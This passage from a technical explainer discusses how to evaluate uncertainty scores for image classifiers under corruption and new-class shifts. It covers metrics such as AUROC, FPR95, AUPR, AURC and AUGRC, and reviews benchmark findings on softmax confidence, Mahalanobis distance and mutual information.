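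Sharma and Dutta use the same idea for the coverage of the worst class. Among many classes, one will have low coverage by chance. With 50 images in each of 1,000 classes and a true coverage of 0.90 in every class, they put the lower limit for the worst class at about 0.70. On blurred photographs of 196 kinds of car, where the limit was 0.69, the worst kind had a coverage of 0.09 to 0.20 at every severity, although overall coverage stayed at about 0.91 until the harshest blur. CLIP's worst kind of car had a coverage of 0.18 even on clean photographs, so the blur wasn't the only cause.

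Prediction sets also depend on which images are used to set the threshold. Long and colleagues found that, across 1,000 random draws of 1,000 clean calibration images, ordinary split conformal prediction averaged 90.1% coverage but reached 90% in only 54.7% of the draws. Coverage from a single draw can easily be a percentage point too high or too low, so a drop from 0.90 to 0.89 between clean images and severity 1 may be due only to the choice of calibration images. The tester should repeat the calibration with many draws before interpreting such a drop.

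## Measuring uncertainty after an abrupt shift

Calibration error has little meaning on a test set of new classes. No prediction can be right, so accuracy is zero in every bin, and the expected calibration error (ECE) equals the average confidence. With K classes, it can't fall below 1/K, the lowest confidence softmax allows. Negative log-likelihood is undefined, since it is computed from the probability of the right class and none of the K classes is right.

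Average confidence also doesn't show how many unknown images a system would reject. Suppose one classifier gives every unknown image a confidence of 0.60, while another gives half of them 0.99 and the other half 0.21. Both average 0.60, but a system that accepts only predictions above 0.90 would reject every unknown image with the first classifier and half of them with the second.

When the labels still apply after the shift, all the measures used for a severity series still work, but each gives a single value rather than a trend. For example, the ImageNet test by Su and colleagues showed that a network was overconfident on new subtypes, but the test has no intermediate steps to show how the network would do on subtypes half as unusual.

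For abrupt shifts, testers rely mostly on ranking metrics, which measure how well an uncertainty score ranks images the system should reject above those it should accept.

### Separating known from unknown images

A system that uses an uncertainty score accepts an image if the score is below a threshold and rejects it otherwise. Raising the threshold makes the system accept more known images and more unknown ones. The ROC curve plots the share of known images accepted against the share of unknown images accepted at every threshold. The area under the curve, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen unknown image has a higher score than a randomly chosen known one.

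AUROC averages over all thresholds, including impractical ones, such as one that rejects half of the known images. The false-positive rate at 95% retention, or FPR95, uses a single threshold, set so that the system accepts 95% of the known images. FPR95 is the share of unknown images that the system also accepts at that threshold, so lower is better. The name can be confusing because "positive" here means a known image, not an alarm.

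AUROC and FPR95 can rank scores differently. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang et al., 2026) compared many scores on an ImageNet classifier. On clean images, softmax confidence had a slightly higher AUROC (86.9%) than the energy score (85.5%), which combines all the logits into one number. But with the threshold set to keep 95% of the known images, softmax confidence let through 44.6% of the unknown images and the energy score 38.3%.

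### The share of unknown images

AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on how common unknown images are, although this strongly affects what share of accepted predictions are wrong in use. Suppose that, at a given threshold, a classifier accepts 950 of 1,000 known images and misclassifies 30 of those 950. If it also accepts 400 of 1,000 unknown images, 430 of its 1,350 accepted predictions are wrong, or 31.9%. If there are only 10 unknown images and it accepts 4 of them, 34 of 954 are wrong, or 3.6%.

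| Unknown images per 1,000 known ones | Unknown images accepted | Wrong predictions among those accepted | Unknown images among those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.2% | 0% |
| 10 | 4 | 3.6% | 11% |
| 100 | 40 | 7.1% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 31.9% | 92% |

In each of the last three rows, the system rejects 60% of the unknown images, so its FPR95 is 40%. With 10 unknown images, even a perfect detector would only reduce the error rate from 3.6% to 3.2%, whereas halving the classifier's mistakes on known images would reduce it to 2.0%. With 1,000 unknown images, the detector has a far larger effect on the error rate.

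In a benchmark, the share of unknown images usually comes from the sizes of the datasets and has nothing to do with any real camera. A test report should state the share it assumed and give readers enough to put in their own. If u is the share of unknown images, k the share of known images accepted, w the share of known images that are both accepted and misclassified, and f the share of unknown images accepted, then

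wrong share of accepted predictions = [(1 − u) · w + u · f] / [(1 − u) · k + u · f].

In the example, k is 0.95, w is 0.03 and f is 0.40. If 5% of a camera's images are unknown, the formula gives 5.3%.

A third common measure, AUPR, does depend on the share of unknown images in the test set. It is the area under the precision-recall curve. If unknown images are the positives, recall is the fraction of unknown images that the system rejects, and precision is the fraction of rejected images that are unknown, as in the last column of the table. At a recall of 60%, precision is 92% with 1,000 unknown images and 11% with 10. Guessing gives an AUPR equal to the share of positives in the test set, so readers need to know that share and which group counts as positive to interpret an AUPR.

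In *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary classifier of 200 bird species had an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) of 85.2% when the unknown images came from ImageNet-O and 36.7% when they came from Places365, with known images counted as positives. The bird test set has 5,794 images, ImageNet-O has 2,000 and the Places365 validation set has 36,500. If Ni and colleagues used the full sets, guessing would give an AUPR of about 74% with ImageNet-O and 14% with Places365, so much of the difference between the two results comes from the sizes of the datasets.

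### Risk and coverage

AUROC and FPR95, as used for unknown images, ignore the 30 misclassified known images in the example. The risk-coverage curve includes them. Coverage here means the share of images on which the system accepts the classifier's answer. (This is not the coverage of prediction sets.) *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) gives the usual definition of selective risk, which for a finite test set is

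selective risk = (sum of the losses on accepted images) / (number of accepted images).

The loss is normally 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, but a tester can choose a different loss if accuracy is misleading, for instance because one class is rare. An accepted image of an unknown class always counts as wrong. With 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown images, the threshold in the example gives a coverage of 67.5% and a selective risk of 31.9%.

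Stricter thresholds lower coverage and, if the score is informative, also lower risk. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Jaeger and colleagues recommended it in 2022 as the main measure for failure detection because it reflects both how often the classifier is wrong and how well the score separates its errors from its correct predictions.

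Two years later, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), a team that included several of the same researchers, argued in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives far too much weight to errors made with high confidence. In an invented example, classifiers A and B each label ten images. A makes one error, on the image where it is most confident. B makes three, on the images ranked fifth, sixth and seventh by confidence. The last two columns show the generalised risk, the replacement Traub and colleagues propose, which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all images, including the rejected ones.

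| Images accepted, most confident first | A: selective risk | B: selective risk | A: generalised risk | B: generalised risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 4 | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 7 | 14% | 43% | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Average over 1 to 10 | 29.3% | 19.7% | 10% | 15% |

B has a clearly better AURC than A, although it makes three times as many errors. This is because A's one error makes the error rate 100% when the system accepts a single image, 50% when it accepts two, and so on. In a test set of 1,000 images, an error on the most confident prediction adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error at rank 500, but only twice as much when generalised risk is used instead.

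AUGRC is the average generalised risk over all levels of coverage, which is the average share of images that the classifier gets wrong without the system detecting the error. Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six datasets and found that switching to AUGRC substantially changed the rankings on five of the datasets.

B is still the better choice for someone who can send 60% of the images to a person, because its four most confident answers are all correct. If the threshold is already fixed, the selective risk at that threshold is the figure to report. An area is for comparing scores before the threshold is known.

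AUGRC has a simple relation to AUROC. Let e be the classifier's error rate, and let AUROC_f be the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. For a large test set,

AUGRC = e²/2 + e · (1 − e) · (1 − AUROC_f).

AUGRC helps with a problem that Jaeger and colleagues describe. Some uncertainty methods change how the network trains, and therefore which images it gets wrong. A method that makes the classifier less accurate may still raise AUROC_f if the added errors are easy to detect. Suppose one classifier is wrong on 5% of images and has an AUROC_f of 85%. A second classifier makes the same errors and an equal number of new ones, which the score separates from correct predictions with an AUROC of 95%. The second classifier has a higher overall AUROC_f, at 90%, but its AUGRC is worse, at 1.4% compared with 0.84%, because more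 of its errors go undetected.

### Shifted images or wrong predictions?

All these measures need a rule for which images the score should flag. The tester can choose shifted images or misclassified ones, and this choice often changes the result more than the choice of measure does.

On new classes, the two rules nearly agree, since every unknown image is shifted and every prediction on it is wrong. They differ only on known images that the classifier gets wrong. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a score does better on the standard tests for OOD detection if it accepts these images. They propose leaving these images out when testing new-class detection. That is sensible for comparing detectors, but not for estimating errors in use, because misclassified known images made up 30 of the 34 accepted errors when the example above had 10 unknown images.

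When a shift preserves the labels, rewarding an uncertainty score for detecting shifted images conflicts with rewarding it for detecting wrong predictions. For example, a classifier might get 50 of 1,000 clean photographs wrong and 100 of 1,000 slightly blurred ones. A score could flag exactly the blurred images or exactly the wrong predictions, but not both.

| Score | AUROC for blurred or clean | AUROC for wrong or right |
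|---|---|---|
| Flags every blurred image | 100% | 59% |
| Flags every wrong prediction | 52.5% | 100% |

The score that flags every wrong prediction is nearly ideal for deciding which answers to trust, but it detects blur barely better than guessing. Its AUROC for blur is 50% plus half the loss in accuracy, which here is 5 points. Real confidence values are graded, so a well-calibrated classifier can exceed that figure. But an AUROC near 100% under mild blur would mean that almost all the blurred images, including the 900 that the classifier got right, had lower confidence than almost all the clean ones.

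Published comparisons often treat detection of corruption as an achievement all the same. Ni and colleagues measured how well several scores separate clean CIFAR-10 images from corrupted ones, averaged over 19 corruptions. For the plain softmax baseline, AUPR rose steadily with severity:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUPR | 56.4% | 61.9% | 65.9% | 69.9% | 75.0% |

Each corruption supplies as many images as the clean test set, so guessing would give an AUPR of about 50%. Ni and colleagues count a higher value as better at every severity, and their method reached 58.8% at severity 1 and 79.7% at severity 5. The extra sensitivity is probably useful at severity 5, where accuracy has usually fallen a long way. At severity 1, flagging a lightly blurred image that the classifier gets right is arguably a mistake, but it raises the AUPR. The AUPR values alone don't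 show how much of the gain comes from such images. Finding out would require the accuracy at each severity, or a second test of how well the score detects wrong predictions.

The average over corruptions also covers very different cases. Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity, with equal numbers of clean and corrupted images. These are some of the AUROC values for softmax confidence:

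| Corruption | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 49.9% | 50.7% | 51.9% | 53.6% | 57.8% |
| Fog | 50.0% | 52.2% | 55.3% | 60.3% | 73.4% |
| Contrast | 50.6% | 56.5% | 62.0% | 70.7% | 90.2% |
| Motion blur | 59.1% | 66.6% | 73.2% | 73.0% | 77.7% |
| JPEG compression | 62.6% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 71.9% | 74.0% |

Mild changes in brightness, fog and contrast barely affected the ranking of confidence values, and neither did defocus blur at severity 1 (AUROC 50.3%). An AUROC of 50% is ideal if accuracy also stayed the same. Motion blur is equally easy to detect at severities 3 and 4, which fits the earlier finding that these two levels damage the pixels by the same amount.

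Chau and colleagues also report results for abrupt shifts. Softmax confidence separated ordinary CIFAR-10 images from house numbers (SVHN) with an AUROC of 92.1%, from CIFAR-100 objects with 85.5%, and from the newly collected photographs of CIFAR-10.1 with 59.9%. Their main results table marks higher values as better for every test set. This is right for CIFAR-100, where the ideal is 100%, but the CIFAR-10.1 photographs show the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, and a classifier that gets most of them right should not be much less confident on them than on the originals. The AUROC of 59.9% therefore does not show that softmax confidence performs poorly, and a method that raised it to 80% might be worse to use.

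Detecting shifted images can be useful even while the predictions are still right. A maintenance crew wants to know that a lens is getting dirty before the classifier starts to fail, so its alarm should respond to mild blur. But somebody still has to decide how much blur warrants an alarm. Jaeger and colleagues object that for label-preserving shifts there is no objective answer to what counts as an outlier, whereas a prediction is either right or wrong. A test report should state whether the goal is to detect shifted images or wrong predictions. For a system that decides image by image whether to trust an answer, wrong predictions are the proper target.

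### When the known images are shifted too

Most out-of-distribution (OOD) tests compare clean known images with clean unknown ones. When a camera is used in fog, both kinds of image are foggy, so a score that responds to fog will also flag the known ones. Test results depend heavily on whether the tester corrupts the known images, the unknown ones or both. Corrupting only the unknown images makes the test too easy, because any score that responds to corruption will do well. If both groups have the same corruption, a score can't separate them by corruption alone.

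Lee and colleagues tested this last case by applying each of the 15 standard corruptions at severity 5 to both known and unknown images. They mixed the two in equal numbers and averaged the results over five sets of unknown images. The table shows their results using softmax confidence, except for CLIP, where they used a similar score based on its text comparisons.

| Known classes and network | AUROC, clean | AUROC, corrupted | FPR95, clean | FPR95, corrupted |
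|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, RegNetY-16GF | 86.9% | 72.8% | 44.6% | 71.6% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 96.4% | 81.4% | 14.4% | 63.1% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-40-2 | 75.3% | 61.6% | 80.4% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-100, Swin-T (a transformer) | 84.3% | 63.4% | 60.2% | 85.4% |

CLIP's AUROC under corruption is still above 80%, but the share of unknown images it accepts as known has more than quadrupled. Several scores that rely on stored statistics of the training images fell below 50% on ImageNet, so they tended to rank corrupted known images as more likely to be unknown than corrupted unknown ones.

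The results also varied with the dataset of unknown images. For the first network in the table, AUROC under corruption was 82.3% on iNaturalist and 62.2% on ImageNet-O. Part of the loss in AUROC under corruption is unavoidable, because at severity 5 some images of both known and unknown objects no longer show the object. The same test at severities 1 to 4 would show the severity at which detection starts to fail.

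Full-spectrum detection is a related test in which the known images include both ordinary and shifted ones, such as corrupted photographs or drawings. The score should separate all of these from images of new classes. Lee and colleagues note that OpenOOD includes settings of this kind. The AUROC for the mixture is the weighted average of the AUROCs for its parts. If a score separates unknown images from clean known ones with an AUROC of 87% and from corrupted known ones with 60%, a test with equal numbers of clean and corrupted known images gives 73.5%. Reporting the two values separately is better, because the average depends on the mix the tester chose.

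The closest test by Lee and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and mixed clean and noisy images in the same batches. Softmax confidence reached an AUROC of only 67.4%, and 62.7% when the batches contained all 15 corruptions. In a mixture like this, a noisy photograph of a known object can easily have lower confidence than a clean photograph of an unknown one.

The share of unknown images can affect even AUROC if the scoring method adapts to the test images. DART, Lee and colleagues' method, sorts each batch into probably known and probably unknown images, keeps a running average of the network's internal features for each group, and scores new images by their distances to the two averages. On the first ImageNet network, its AUROC was 96.1% on clean images and 89.1% on corrupted ones, far higher than that of softmax confidence. But half of the images in those batches were unknown,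 which makes the average for unknown images easy to estimate. Lee and colleagues warn that batches with very unequal numbers of known and unknown images can disrupt the method, although they report that it stays reliable with 1% unknown images if it is initialized well. When they mixed all five sets of unknown images, its AUROC dropped to 68.1%. Tests of such a method should cover several shares of unknown images, including the share expected in use.

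FPR95 has a further weakness when the known images are shifted, because the tester resets the threshold for each corruption to keep 95% of them. A deployed system uses a threshold chosen earlier, usually on clean images. If fog lowers confidence equally on known and unknown images, AUROC and FPR95 may not change, even if the old threshold now rejects half of the known images. The tester should therefore also apply the clean threshold to the shifted images and report the share of known images it still accepts and the share of accepted predictions that are wrong.

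## Choosing an uncertainty score for each kind of shift

Most of the results so far used softmax confidence as the uncertainty score, but the same network can supply several others. In experiments, softmax confidence is hard to beat when the images still belong to the training classes. For new classes, the best score changes with the network and the test set. These findings give little support to the simple theory many researchers use to choose a score, which assigns one kind of score to corrupted images and another to new classes.

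### How each score is computed

Four scores need only the logits z of a single network. The maximum softmax probability is the confidence itself. Entropy uses the probabilities p of all the classes:

entropy = −(sum over classes of p · ln p).

It is 0 when one class has all the probability and ln K when all K classes are equal. The maximum logit is the largest z, before softmax. Energy combines all the logits:

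energy = −ln(sum over classes of exp(z)).

High entropy, high energy, a low maximum probability or a low maximum logit indicates uncertainty. This table gives the four scores for some cat, dog and fox logits. The first two rows are for the clear and blurred cat photographs from the beginning.

| Logits | Maximum probability | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 3 | −3.17 |
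| 1.5, 1, 0 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.5 | −2.10 |
| −7, −9, −10 | 0.84 | 0.52 | −7 | 6.83 |
| 5, 5, 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 5 | −5.70 |

The third row shows why people use the maximum logit and energy to detect new classes. No class has a high logit, but the softmax confidence is the same as in the first row. The fourth row shows the drawback of these two scores. Cat and dog have similarly high logits, so the network will often be wrong, yet this image is the least uncertain of the four by both scores.

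Mahalanobis distance ignores the logits and uses the network's features, the numbers that the last layer turns into logits. The tester runs the training images through the network, computes the average feature vector μ of each class, and estimates how the features spread around these averages (the covariance matrix Σ). For a new image with features h,

distance² = smallest value over classes of (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

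The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to differences in directions where the training features vary a lot. Suppose the features of cats have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, and two images lie 2 units from the cat average, one in each direction. The first image has a Mahalanobis distance of 1, and the second has a distance of 4.

In *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, Yoon and Kim (2024) trained a softmax classifier on a toy problem with two crescent-shaped clouds of points. The classifier was uncertain along the boundary between the crescents and confident nearly everywhere else, including at a separate cluster of points unlike anything in training. A score based on distance to the training data would have flagged that cluster.

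### Splitting the entropy of several networks

The last score, mutual information, needs several networks trained for the same task. It measures how much their predictions disagree.

Let p_m be the probabilities from network m, and let p̄ be the average over all M networks. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average:

H(p̄) = −(sum over classes of p̄ · ln p̄).

Since p̄ is the average of the p_m, the first p̄ in each term can be replaced by that average, which gives

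H(p̄) = average over networks of [−(sum over classes of p_m · ln p̄)].

Now ln p̄ equals ln p_m − ln(p_m / p̄). Substituting this splits the expression in two:

H(p̄) = average of [−(sum of p_m · ln p_m)] + average of [sum of p_m · ln(p_m / p̄)].

The first part is the expected entropy, which is the average of the networks' entropies. The second is the mutual information between the predicted class and the choice of network. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all the networks give the same probabilities. Gillis and Trappenberg explain in their survey that expected entropy is usually interpreted as aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information as epistemic uncertainty.

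The examples below use the ten cat-or-dog networks from the first section. The first two ensembles are the ones described there, and the third is a milder version of the second.

| Ensemble | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten: 0.5 cat, 0.5 dog | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Five: 0.99 cat; five: 0.99 dog | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Five: 0.7 cat; five: 0.7 dog | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |

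The average prediction is an even split each time, so the total can't tell the ensembles apart. The split separates the first two clearly.

The third row illustrates a criticism by Wimmer and colleagues that Gillis and Trappenberg report. Half the networks predict cat and half predict dog, but the method of splitting the uncertainty attributes 88% of it to ambiguity, because each network is unsure. One alternative is to average the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, over pairs of networks. The average is 0.17 for the third ensemble and 2.25 for the second. But it has no upper limit, so a single network that gives some class a probability near zero can dominate it. Gillis and Trappenberg don't recommend any pairwise measure over the others for detecting unfamiliar images, and say that experiments are needed to choose among them.

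Mutual information has an upper limit. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, stress that disagreement among M networks can add at most ln M to the entropy, or 1.61 for five networks. Five networks that are each certain of a different class reach this limit, so an even stranger image can't raise the score. A more common problem, which probably matters more, is that all the networks can make the same confident mistake. For example, 525 classifiers mostly labelled the viceroy butterflies as monarchs. An ensemble of those classifiers would agree on most of the viceroys, so its mutual information would be low.

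### The theory that matches scores to shifts

Corruption destroys information in an image, so aleatoric uncertainty should rise. An image of a new class may be perfectly sharp, but the training set did not determine what the networks should predict for it. They should extrapolate differently and so disagree, which should raise epistemic uncertainty. On this view, expected entropy or softmax confidence suits a series of increasingly severe corruptions, and mutual information or another measure of epistemic uncertainty suits a test set of new classes.

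Recent papers match the score to the kind of shift in their tests. Yoon and Kim use aleatoric uncertainty to score corrupted CIFAR-10 images at severities 1 to 5 in their main comparison, and both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to score images from new classes. Two years later, *GEM-FI* does the same. Those comparison tables don't show whether the epistemic score would have done just as well on corrupted images.

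Yoon and Kim report both scores for new classes, and the results are almost identical. With house numbers as the unknown images, the AUPR was 85.50% for the aleatoric score and 85.54% for the epistemic score. With CIFAR-100, the figures were 88.16% and 88.19%.

The formulas suggest why. Their network outputs a positive number α for each class, and dividing each α by their sum, α₀, gives the class probabilities. The largest probability is the aleatoric score, and α₀ is the epistemic score. Each α is exp(s · z), where z is the class's logit and s is a number between 0 and 1 that is low when the image's features are rare among the training images. The aleatoric score is therefore the softmax confidence of the scaled logits s · z, and ln α₀ is their negative energy. A low s flattens the probabilities and usually shrinks α₀, so both scores carry the same information about how familiar the image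 is.

*GEM-FI* tested three versions of its method, which extends Yoon and Kim's. These are the AUROC values for CIFAR-10 classifiers on new classes:

| Version | House numbers, aleatoric | House numbers, epistemic | CIFAR-100, aleatoric | CIFAR-100, epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM-CORE | 94.8% | 94.4% | 87.3% | 83.6% |
| GEM-MIX | 93.1% | 81.3% | 84.0% | 74.6% |
| GEM-FI | 93.7% | 95.1% | 88.1% | 89.1% |

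The epistemic score performs best only in the last row. The version in that row was also the only one trained with artificial outliers, and the training pushed down the evidence for every class on them. The epistemic score's advantage may therefore come from the outliers and not from any natural link between new classes and epistemic uncertainty. Even for this version, mutual information had the highest AUPR for detecting house numbers (93.1%), but entropy had the highest AUROC (95.4%).

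An appendix to *GEM-FI* accepts that aleatoric uncertainty, which the theory predicts will rise with corruption, may not rise reliably at low severities, because the network can still find enough evidence for the class. At severity 2, the full method separated clean from corrupted images with an AUPR of 59.4%, compared with 61.9% for plain softmax confidence. The lack of a reliable rise is not a fault if the predictions are still correct, but it limits the theory to corruption that makes images hard to classify.

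### The FD-Shifts study

FD-Shifts is the broadest direct test of these ideas. Jaeger and colleagues built this benchmark to compare methods from several research fields that had rarely been compared with one another. They trained classifiers on six image collections: wildlife photographs, tissue slides, 13 broad ImageNet categories, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers. They tested them on images without a shift, images from subtypes or sites missing from training, and images of new classes. For the two CIFAR sets, they also tested the 15 standard corruptions at five severities. For some of the new-class tests, they held back 40% of a collection's classes during training.

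They compared 12 scores on convolutional networks and 9 on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Softmax confidence, entropy and maximum logit each had a plain version and one that used Monte Carlo dropout. This method runs the same image through the network 50 times, switching off different random parts each time, to produce 50 predictions that can serve as an ensemble. They also computed expected entropy and mutual information from these predictions. The remaining scores came from three methods that train a network to estimate its own reliability and, on the transformer only, from Mahalanobis distance.

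All results are areas under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which measure how well an uncertainty score identifies wrong predictions, not shifted images. The values here are multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better.

No method from the literature beat softmax confidence across the whole range. Either the plain or the dropout version of softmax confidence was best or nearly best on all the ordinary test sets and all the label-preserving shifts. The three trained methods did poorly on datasets other than those their inventors had used. For instance, ConfidNet, one of the three, had an AURC of 143 on ordinary wildlife photographs, compared with 62.3 for plain softmax confidence.

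The detectors built for new classes helped on some new-class tests only. These are results for the vision transformer:

| Trained on | Tested on | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary images | 0.95 | 1.27 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | Corrupted images | 9.77 | 10.4 | 16.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (new classes) | 192 | 192 | 185 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet (new classes) | 208 | 205 | 185 |
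| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (new classes) | 404 | 401 | 410 |
| Tissue slides | Slides from other hospitals | 62.5 | 61.0 | 95.1 |
| Wildlife | Species held back in training | 267 | 271 | 360 |
| House numbers | Digits held back in training | 147 | 146 | 124 |

Mahalanobis distance is far worse than softmax confidence on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but better on TinyImageNet. The gain on TinyImageNet is proportionally larger than the raw AURC values suggest, because even a perfect score can't bring the AURC to zero in a new-class test, where every unknown image the system accepts counts as an error. With equal numbers of known and unknown images, the lowest possible AURC is about 153. Softmax confidence is 55 above that minimum and Mahalanobis distance is 32 above, so switching to Mahalanobis distance removes about 40% of the avoidable AURC.

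The reversal probably occurs because Mahalanobis distance measures how unfamiliar an image is. A noisy image of a cat is unfamiliar, but the transformer still classifies most such images correctly, so ranking them below clean images leads to many correct predictions being rejected. Predictions on images from a new class are always wrong, so rejecting those images can only help.

But the distance score doesn't always do better on new classes. It does slightly worse on house numbers, which look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs, and much worse on the species missing from the wildlife set. Its result on TinyImageNet alone would have led someone to recommend it for wildlife cameras, where it was the worst of the nine scores.

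Jaeger and colleagues also checked whether mutual information has the special role in practice that it has in theory. The table compares mutual information with expected entropy, both computed from the dropout predictions, for the CIFAR-10 classifiers.

| Test images | Convolutional: expected entropy | Convolutional: mutual information | Transformer: expected entropy | Transformer: mutual information |
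|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.49 | 5.71 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Corrupted | 80.6 | 88.2 | 17.7 | 18.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 223 | 227 | 194 | 197 |
| TinyImageNet | 196 | 212 | 197 | 200 |
| House numbers | 429 | 453 | 407 | 411 |

Mutual information trails in every row, including the last three, where it should lead if it captured ignorance. There were exceptions on other datasets. For the convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, mutual information was slightly ahead on house numbers (535 to 544) and TinyImageNet (302 to 308). Jaeger and colleagues concluded that the two types of uncertainty could not be told apart by the benefits each should bring.

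However, dropout is a weak test of the theory because all 50 predictions come from one set of trained weights. Gillis and Trappenberg note that such predictions are much more alike than those of separately trained networks. An ensemble of separately trained networks would be a fairer test.

### When high confidence rounds to 1

Softmax confidence did this well only because Jaeger and colleagues noticed a numerical problem that can ruin it. In the usual 32-bit format, the numbers a computer can store just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so the confidence rounds to exactly 1 when the top logit leads the others by roughly 17 or more. All such images then tie, and their ranking is lost.

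For the vision transformer on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, 82% of the 32-bit confidence values rounded to 1. The AURC was 3.48 with 32-bit numbers and 0.95 with 64-bit ones. Mahalanobis distance scored 1.48 on the same test, so the rounding alone would have made it look better than confidence. Storing the logits in 16 bits to save disk space raised the AURC to 7.61. The convolutional network was less confident, and only about 1.5% of its 32-bit values rounded to 1, which made almost no difference.

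Jaeger and colleagues advise converting the logits to 64 bits before applying softmax, or dividing them all by a constant first so that the gaps between them shrink. Another way is to skip the division in softmax and compute

sum over the other classes of exp(z − z_top),

where z_top is the largest logit. This equals 1/confidence − 1, so it puts the images in the same order as confidence does, but very small values stay distinct. A comparison in which a new score beats the softmax confidence of a highly accurate transformer deserves a check for this error, especially if the baseline has many values of exactly 1.

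### Later comparisons

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) repeated the new-class part of FD-Shifts with 22 scores, including energy and many newer ones. They grouped the unknown datasets into near, middle and far by their distance from the training images in CLIP's feature space. For each setting, they looked for the group of scores that a statistical test couldn't distinguish from the best one.

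For telling wrong predictions from right ones on ordinary images, scores based on the softmax probabilities won on both types of network. For new classes, the result depended on the network and the distance:

| Test | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on ordinary images | Softmax-type scores | Softmax-type scores |
| Near new classes | Energy, maximum logit | No consistent winner |
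| Middle and far new classes | Scores that compare features with class averages or class boundaries | Scores that measure how much of the features the main training directions fail to explain |

This confirms the older result and adds detail. Plain Mahalanobis distance was rarely in the top group. A version with normalised features beat it in 93% of the comparisons on the convolutional networks, but was rarely in the top group either. On ImageNet, however, the normalised version was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other.

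Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to predict a shortlist of good scores for a network from the arrangement of its training features, without using any unknown images. They measured how far the best score on the shortlist fell short of the best score overall. For a new convolutional network, this shortfall was 55% to 80% smaller than with the best single fixed score. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well, so choosing a score for those networks still requires testing on unknown images. The study didn't test corrupted images, so it doesn't show whether the newer scores would have the same reversal as Mahalanobis distance.

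A literature review in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) also concludes that elaborate scores rarely beat the simple ones at detecting wrong predictions. It cites a benchmark on medical images under shift in which no score was best throughout. The review relies on earlier evaluations, so it adds little independent evidence, but it suggests that nobody had overturned the result by October 2026.

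Aldomà and colleagues ran a fairer test of mutual information, using five networks trained separately on CIFAR-10. They tested the networks on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% images of house numbers. The house numbers did not have systematically higher mutual information than the CIFAR-10 images. When the system rejected the most uncertain images first, mutual information gave the worst risk-coverage curve, behind both expected entropy and softmax confidence.

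Their networks were small, with an accuracy of about 68%. As a result, roughly a quarter of the test images were ordinary CIFAR-10 images that the network misclassified, more than the share of house numbers. The risk-coverage test therefore favored scores that detect ordinary mistakes at least as much as scores that detect new classes. Mutual information did not differ between the two sets of images, which is better evidence against the theory. Aldomà and colleagues also cite three other studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which aleatoric scores detected unfamiliar images better than epistemic ones.

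They repeated the experiment with noisy CIFAR-10 images in place of the house numbers. Mutual information was very similar for clean and noisy images, and detecting the noise was even harder than detecting the house numbers.

Mutual information also rose along with expected entropy in these experiments. Part of the reason may be that the same difference in logits between two networks changes their probabilities much less when both are confident. Suppose two networks classify images as cat or dog, and the cat logit minus the dog logit is 1 higher in the second network than in the first. If the values are 0 and 1, the probabilities for cat are 0.50 and 0.73. If they are 5 and 6, the probabilities are 0.993 and 0.998. Disagreement therefore appears mostly on images where the networks are already unsure.

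*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi et al., 2024), which reported the high correlations mentioned in the first section, also found that the classifiers and their uncertainty estimates both got worse on CIFAR-10 images with only a slight shift. None of the methods gave highly accurate estimates of aleatoric uncertainty, which the study checked against disagreement between human labellers. A tester therefore has no reliable way to attribute a rise in uncertainty to either ambiguity or ignorance.

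Aldomà and colleagues conclude that a system needs a third quantity, the probability of the image itself under the training distribution. In their mixture test, multiplying softmax confidence by the true value of this probability clearly improved the risk-coverage curve. The true value is unavailable in practice, and they acknowledge that networks trained to estimate it can assign higher probability to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. Mahalanobis distance, which is computed on features, is a rough substitute with the mixed results described above.

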